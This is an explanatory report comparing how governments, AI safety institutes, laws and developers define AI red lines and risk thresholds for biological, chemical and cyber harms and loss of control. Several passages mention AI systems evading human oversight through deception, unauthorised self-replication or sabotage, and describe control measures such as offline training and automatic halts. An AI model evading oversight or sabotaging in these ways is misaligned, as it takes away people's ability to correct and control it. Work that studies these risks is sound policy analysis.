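# Agreeing common definitions of AI red lines among AI safety institutes

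## What AI red lines are and what has been agreed about them

An AI red line is a stated limit on the capabilities an AI system may have, what it may do, or what people may use it for. Those who set it consider crossing it unacceptable, at least without specified safeguards. Governments, AI developers and campaigners have set many red lines since 2023, most of them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. These lines usually concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. The groups setting them agree on these subjects but not on where to draw the lines. For example, two developers can both rule out help with biological weapons but differ on how much help is too much, who would be receiving it, and what alternatives it should be compared with.

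In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union announced plans to work together on thresholds. By December 2026, no common threshold was publicly known.

The term "red line" can mean either a ban or a condition, so anyone comparing two red lines has to check which is meant. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, is led by Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety. Its website (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, 2025) defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Developers mostly write conditional lines. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, defines a threshold as the point where a model needs closer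 inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. A model that crosses such a threshold can still be released to the public.

### Five kinds of limit

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. The thresholds that developers have published for biology are the standard example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most of these thresholds are slight variations on the question of whether the model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

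A risk threshold is a level of expected or possible harm. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier developers, contains one, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* as a risk of contributing to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They stress that a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself, because harm also depends on who gets hold of the model and how well likely targets can defend themselves. A very capable model behind tight access controls might therefore cross a capability threshold but stay below a risk threshold.

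A limit on computing power applies to the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. A developer can work out the number of operations before there is a model to test, but this number is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

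A limit on behaviour restricts what an AI system does, whatever its user wants. A common example is that a system must never copy itself without human approval. A limit on use restricts what people do with AI, such as a rule that no government may let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons.

One danger can fall under several of these. With biological weapons, a capability threshold is crossed if the model could give serious help, a limit on behaviour if it doesn't refuse when someone asks, and a limit on use if the person asking has broken a rule. A model that could help but reliably refuses has crossed the capability threshold but stayed within the limit on behaviour. Even the Global Call's organisers blur this distinction between capability and behaviour when they explain "AI behaviors" as what AI systems can do.

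Some kinds of limit are also easier to test than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog that does not represent the OECD's own views, describes how a line often begins in practice as two boundaries, with clearly acceptable conduct on one side, clearly unacceptable conduct on the other and a grey area between them that regulators and experts narrow by working through cases. This approach suits self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act, but it suits "power-seeking" badly, because it is hard to write a definition that allows a system to gather more computing power for a harmless task and still catches the dangerous version. Jackson and colleagues describe existing capability thresholds as largely qualitative, and argue that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but lacks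 the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

### Uplift, baseline, elicitation and release

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups a similar but harmless task, letting only one group use the system, and comparing the results.

Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline, which is what people can do without the AI system. Almost any current model gives large uplift to a person who would otherwise have only a textbook, but the same model may give little to someone who already has a search engine and last year's models. The developers' phrase "other available resources" doesn't specify which baseline to use. Jackson and colleagues add that records of attempts made without AI are becoming scarce as attackers and everyone else adopt it, so experiments with recruited participants may soon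 be the only way to make the comparison.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do in a test. Testers may give the model tools, allow it repeated attempts or remove its tendency to refuse. If they make a weak effort, a capable model gets a low score and appears to be below a threshold it has in fact passed. In risk modelling, elicitation means getting probability estimates from human experts, and Jackson and colleagues use the word that way. Anyone drafting a common glossary would first have to separate the two meanings.

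The release condition is who can use a model and how. It ranges from use by the developer's own staff only to public release of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that people need to run the model on their own machines. A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut users off, but it can do neither once the weights are public. A level of ability that is tolerable in a hosted service may therefore not be tolerable in a model anyone can download.

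### What the institutes do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI or studies its safety, whatever its official name. The UK set up the first one. According to a UK government press release, the US, Japan and Singapore had launched their own by May 2024. Canada, South Korea and France have since followed, India has an institute too, and the European Commission's AI Office does comparable work for the EU. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* describes the American center as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models.

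The institutes mainly test AI models and work on better ways of testing them. Most published thresholds are written by developers, in safety frameworks, or by legislators, in laws such as Senate Bill 53 and the AI Act. The people best placed to find out whether a model has crossed a red line therefore seldom decide where that line is. To agree on common definitions, the institutes would have to reconcile texts that they mostly have no power to change.

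### The promise made in Seoul

The idea that governments should jointly agree thresholds dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which followed the first summit, held six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. The Seoul summit produced two promises, one from governments and one from companies.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it in full. The signatories planned to work with industry, civil society and academia "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing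 proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The wording is cautious even for a ministerial text, since the signatories aimed only to produce proposals that others would then consider.

The ministers named two sources of severe risk. One was a model's ability to give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, for instance by using deception or replicating without permission. Neither passage mentions cyberattacks, which have since become a standard category in developers' frameworks.

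Public accounts of the statement described firmer commitments than its text contained. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* said that countries were agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers' sentence about thresholds does not include the word "shared". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the 27 nations and the EU as setting red lines, though the article acknowledged that the statement lacked specificity. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

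A day earlier, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial archive copy of the full text. Each company promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it had arrived at them. Each also promised, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds.

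The two promises describe different thresholds. The ministers' threshold is the point where risk becomes severe, while the companies' is the point where already severe risks become intolerable. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, distinguished between them when she said that companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

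The Commitments also let each company choose what its thresholds would measure. A threshold could be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or some other factor, provided that someone could assess whether a model had breached it. Home governments would give input "as appropriate". With that much freedom, the sixteen companies were unlikely to set comparable thresholds.

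The companies had the same deadline as the governments, the summit in France in February 2025. A month later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Four more firms had joined the original sixteen by then, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline. No joint proposals on thresholds from the governments have come to light, either from before the summit or since.

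### From safety institutes to measurement

The Seoul summit's most durable result was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024. At the summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU had declared a "shared ambition" to link their institutes. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, all of which signed the Ministerial Statement. The other eighteen signatories, including India, are not members in their own right, and neither is China.

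In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and describes the Network's purpose as building shared, internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. It does not mention thresholds or red lines. The Network's 2026 guidance also concerns measurement, and a standing working group on common definitions remains a proposal.

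A narrower remit need not be a retreat, because countries that cannot agree how to measure uplift will not get far in agreeing how much of it is too much. But measurement was still poor in mid-2026. Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, compared policymakers' position to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a shared definition of a car. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay calls for the Network to work with the UN's new scientific panel on AI to settle what to measure and how.

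### The Global Call and the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, with the support of more than 200 prominent signatories and over 50 organisations. Those figures have since grown to more than 300 and 90. The signatories urged governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

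The Call's organisers give examples of red lines, from nuclear command to self-replication, but endorse none of them and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Their timetable was also more modest than their headline demand, because even if every step had succeeded, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026. States might endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would consult on clear and verifiable ones. The year would end with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them.

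The organisers report that participants in six workshops across five countries repeatedly identified the same six areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They see this as a sign of possible convergence on what is unacceptable. It is evidence that people who had come to discuss red lines agree on the topics, but not that they agree on where the line should run within each one. Developers who address the same topic already differ on that.

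Governments discussed AI a great deal in the autumn of 2026 but made less progress on common limits. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, and the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The US and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking governments to agree on red lines, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported. Two weeks later President Trump told the Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An agreement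 without the US would leave out most of the leading developers, which are based there.

Talks on autonomous weapons, one of the Call's examples, show how slow even a long-established negotiation can be. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in Geneva on 21 November, after more than a decade of discussion, states gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord and made no commitment to binding rules. A proposal by seven countries to open negotiations on a rule book failed.

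No international agreement on AI red lines was publicly known at the start of December 2026. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to draw up, within a year, a worldwide framework for handling the dangers of AI, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline would fall in November 2027, almost eleven months after the Call's and well after he leaves office.

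## Collecting the definitions now in use

A working group reconciling AI red lines would need to start with an inventory that gives the version and date of each definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, went through five versions between February and July 2026. In the fourth, the company rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). An official who quoted "Anthropic's threshold" in April could therefore have been using different wording from one who quoted it in June.

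### What the institutes publish

No national AI safety institute is publicly known to have set its own threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes test results and research on trends but leaves release decisions to developers. The American center has evaluated both American and Chinese models and publishes some of its findings. Japan's institute has written guides to evaluation and to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Singapore's institute has worked on joint tests with other members of the Network. The Korean, Canadian and French bodies mostly carry out, fund or coordinate research.

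The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it enforces a legally binding threshold. But legislators wrote that threshold, and the European Commission as a whole has the power to adjust it.

China has no single equivalent of the British or American institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research organisations, acts as their counterpart in international meetings. The two Chinese texts that resemble red lines come from other bodies, one from a national standards committee and the other from a state-backed laboratory working with a consultancy.

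The correct inventory entry for most institutes is therefore "none". These institutes have no national thresholds to give up in negotiations, but they also have no agreed positions for the working group to start from. Nor can anyone infer a threshold from their test results. One institute may report that a model completed most of a simulated cyberattack, and another may reproduce the result exactly, without either having decided whether that level of capability is acceptable.

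### Limits in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls "high-impact capabilities". A model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

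A developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model that crosses the line is not automatically banned, although the Commission can order its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

The Act's Code of Practice (July 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that signatories must also give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, but the signatories set the thresholds between risk tiers themselves. One developer's framework, published by METR (2025), uses the same four categories, with tiers that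 the developer defines by model capability.

California's Senate Bill 53 has two triggers, and summaries often run them together. One decides who is subject to the law. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the fullest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The other defines the danger. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

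- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Because the damage must come from a single incident, a hundred cyberattacks that each destroyed $50 million of property would not meet the law's threshold, even though they would do $5 billion of damage in total. The law also excludes risks from information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is in effect a baseline, though the law does not use the word.

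Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, but it does not prohibit models that pose a catastrophic risk. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic listed the other main duties: publishing a report before releasing a powerful new model, giving notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and providing confidential summaries of risks from models used only inside the company. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework and say it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The law may therefore reward companies for writing vague frameworks, which are hard to violate.

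New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists the same harm figures for it as for California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter in that it forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but looser in that it set that harm at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the text close to California's and removed the ban. The amended act requires developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

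South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

These compute limits differ by a factor of ten. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside the Californian and Korean rules.

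### Two Chinese frameworks

No Chinese law is publicly known to set a capability or compute threshold for frontier models. The closest government text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee on cybersecurity issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025. It lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control among the dangers of AI, and it grades risks by a system's capability, where people use it and how widely. It does not set a numerical threshold at which development or release must stop.

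The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI first published in July 2025, defines a "red line" as an intolerable threshold and a "yellow line" as an early warning below it. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, as usual while they continue to monitor it. They should strengthen safeguards and control the release if a model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development, deployment or both if it crosses a red line. The laboratory applied the framework to recent models in 2025 and placed all of them in the green and yellow zones.

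A glossary would have to match these levels by what they require developers to do. OpenAI's High capability level requires safeguards before release, so its nearest Chinese equivalent is the yellow line. Translating it as "red line" would wrongly imply that the developer must stop.

### Developers' thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the cyber wording in full. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

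A model reaches the Critical level if, given suitable tools, it can produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" across many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a goal.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has a single cyber threshold. A model crosses it when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds as qualitative and notes that the company derives them from "ongoing analysis" that the framework does not detail.

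Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, and that none of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. The first conclusion is right about the kind of attack, but the two definitions differ on when a developer must act. OpenAI's level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the extra harm that would follow. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could reach OpenAI's High level and remain below Google DeepMind's threshold.

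Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 named sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, and it is still absent from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic also publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, with tiers for cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anyone who collected only the company's better-known policy would miss this document and could wrongly record Anthropic as having no cyber limit.

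The two documents also use "catastrophic risk" differently. In a footnote to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic explains that it uses the phrase in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions to its compliance documents. In those documents, the phrase can also refer to an incident with 51 serious injuries.

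### Developers' thresholds for biological weapons

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables "novice" actors to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not a complete beginner. The baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the Critical level if it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without a person.

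Anthropic has two thresholds. The lower one applies to a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic's definition is close to OpenAI's High level, but two differences in wording could change how a real case is classified. Anthropic's covers deploying the weapon as well as producing it, and sets a minimum for how much damage the weapon could do. OpenAI's mentions only creation and sets no minimum. A model that helped someone make a known agent, but gave no help with using it, would fit OpenAI's wording more easily than Anthropic's.

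A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. The policy defines this test in unusual detail. The test concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes but would, without the model, have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. With these details, an evaluator would know what to compare the model with, but would still have to judge whether it replaces the specialist.

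Google DeepMind's threshold covers all four CBRN categories. It concerns help for people with low to medium resources and, like the cyber threshold, additional expected harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline, Anthropic uses 2023, and Google DeepMind, at least in its cyber threshold, uses a world without generative AI. An entry that left out the baseline would make these leading developers' wording look more alike than it is.

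### What a crossed threshold sets in motion

According to AiNews's summary, OpenAI's framework calls for strong safeguards before deployment at its High level, and during development as well at its Critical level. Version 2 of the framework adds that development should halt until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

The Critical level was first used in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model, Astra. It then held back much of its Astra-related work until it could meet a tougher security standard. This is precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot show that the model is under it. OpenAI made a firm finding on 1 September in *Path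 to Astra*, which declared Astra the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. An inventory should record the two steps separately, since a developer that waits for proof will act later than one that acts on doubt, even if their thresholds are identical.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. The current policy is less firm, and it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For the lower biological threshold, the company plans to maintain protections such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, vetting of users who need exemptions, and security controls. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding. Developers should make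 a strong argument that the model, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it states that it cannot commit unilaterally to following the recommendations as a whole.

The policy still promises delay in one situation. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will hold back development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. A model is "highly capable" if it meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company determined in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models.

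Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. Meta's framework, as the Future of Life Institute described it in 2025, tied its levels to decisions more directly than the other three. Under it, Meta would release a model rated moderate, withhold one rated high, and stop developing one rated critical, meaning that the model could uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario.

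Competition weakens several of these commitments. Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour by considering marginal risk, the risk that its own model adds to what is already available. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. In METR's survey of twelve published policies, which Anterola and colleagues cite, nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development, so a company that has set a threshold has not necessarily said when it would stop.

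### Revisions since July 2026

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No finished replacement was publicly known at the start of December, so version 2 is still the text to quote.

OpenAI published new safeguards on 18 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes separate measures for research, use inside the company and release to others. OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access, stops the work automatically if monitoring finds that a model has got online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These safeguards set out how to handle a dangerous model but do not change the definition of one.

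The latest publicly known version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported in November that the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Anterola and colleagues were still using version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy in July.

### The limits side by side

The table gives the thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, together with the legal triggers. Quotation marks show the developers' own words.

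| Who sets the limit | What counts towards it | Level | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes (UK, US, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France) | Test results, where they publish them | No threshold publicly known | Nothing automatic; developers or regulators decide |
| EU AI Act | Training compute, as a sign of high-impact capabilities | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model |
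| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Tiers that each developer defines | Bring the risk down to an acceptable level, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and revenue, for coverage; possible harm from one incident, for catastrophic risk | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish a framework and keep to it; report before release; report incidents within 15 days |
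| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Possible harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | From January 2027, publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Training compute | At least 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, submit results to the ministry |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework (guidance) | Setting, capability and scale of use | Grades without a numerical stopping point | Precautions suited to the grade |
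| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (voluntary) | Dangerous capabilities and the conditions in which they could cause harm | Yellow line; red line | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspend development, deployment or both |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Capability | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Capability | Zero-day exploits across many hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks, without human guidance | Safeguards during development too; halt until they are specified |
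| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Uplift over the tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Capability | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the process without a person | Safeguards during development too; halt until they are specified |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Extra harm compared with a world without generative AI | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Safety case before release |
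| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Uplift to people with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Safety case before release |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Tiers in the separate Frontier Compliance Framework | Risk assessment and mitigation under that framework |
| Anthropic, existing chemical and biological weapons | Help to people with basic technical backgrounds | "significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons | Maintain current protections; a strong safety argument is recommended |
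| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Substitution for rare experts, compared with the AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Extend the protections to more uses; a stronger safety argument is recommended |

The amount of harm these limits refer to varies even more than their wording. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's figure for property damage is at least a hundred times lower. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under Senate Bill 53 but fall well short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind puts no figure on "severe scale". Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in all twelve companies they assessed, each of which scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would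 tolerate.

### Dangers that some texts leave out

The definitions differ most clearly on manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice, Google DeepMind's framework and the Shanghai framework include it. Senate Bill 53 does not list it among its catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for it. OpenAI had one until April 2025, when it removed the category on the ground that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The old Critical level, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. thezvi objected to the removal, arguing that a problem which needs a response from society can still need one from the developer. A working group could not settle the question by comparing thresholds, because the parties disagree about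 whether manipulation should have one.

Loss of control appears in more of the texts, but they describe different events. Senate Bill 53 covers a model evading the control of its developer or user where the result could be harm on the scale the law sets. Anthropic's threshold applies earlier, to AI systems with enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, whether or not they show any sign of doing so. OpenAI has no threshold under that name, but its framework lists undermining safeguards among the subjects for further study. Stelling and colleagues judged safeguards against loss of control to be "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, with most companies describing research they hope to do. The inventory contains less to harmonise on loss of control than on the other danger that ministers named in Seoul.

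Not every developer's thresholds cover nuclear and radiological weapons, though many summaries refer to "CBRN thresholds" as if they did. Google DeepMind's framework and the EU's Code cover all four categories. OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical weapons and was still studying the other two categories when it published version 2 of its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also limits its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's compliance framework covers all four categories.

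Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A common list compiled from these companies' frameworks would have the same omission unless the institutes added their own procedure for finding new risks.

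## Sorting the disagreements by cause

Two thresholds differ in substance only if some model would cross one and not the other. To find the cause of a disagreement, a drafter can describe a model, including what it can do, who uses it and under what conditions it is released, and check it against both thresholds. The drafter then changes one feature at a time until the model crosses only one of them. The last feature changed is a cause of the disagreement. If no change has this effect, the thresholds differ only in phrasing.

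Disagreements among the thresholds now in use have six common causes: what the threshold counts, which user it assumes, what baseline it uses, how severe the harm must be, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens when the threshold is crossed. Most pairs of thresholds differ in several of these ways at once, so the drafter should change only one feature at a time.

### Ability or harm

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks depends on a model's abilities, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the extra harm expected from the model. A model that can attack a reasonably well-defended company from start to finish on its own reaches OpenAI's High level whoever has access to it, since OpenAI's definition does not mention access. If the developer gives access only to fifty vetted security teams, the model may still be well below Google DeepMind's threshold, because the teams will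 mostly use it to find and fix flaws. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model's abilities stay the same but the expected harm rises, perhaps past Google DeepMind's threshold.

Converting one kind of threshold into the other requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, how much damage each success would do and how much the release condition would hinder them. Anterola and colleagues tried this for cyberattacks. They had to supply many of the figures themselves, and they left out the help the same model gives defenders, so they treat their estimate of harm as an upper bound.

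Experts discussed the same difficulty in February 2025, at a meeting that the UK's institute and the OECD's AI unit organised at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post that gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's, reports that several participants found it hard to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Aviation regulators can require that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Participants pointed out that frontier AI has a short record of incidents, changes constantly and has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks in this way. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

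Experts also disagree about whether capability thresholds should depend on risk thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds scored 0.54, indicating mild support. Respondents from the private sector were neutral on average (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70).

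### The user and the baseline

OpenAI's High level for biology concerns help to "novice" actors, and Google DeepMind's threshold concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues take the two phrases to imply a similar level of expertise, but "novice" describes a person's skill and "resourced" describes their means. A trained virologist without money or a laboratory has few resources but is not a novice, while a wealthy group without a scientist is a novice with ample resources. A model that gave serious help only to the virologist could count towards Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's High level.

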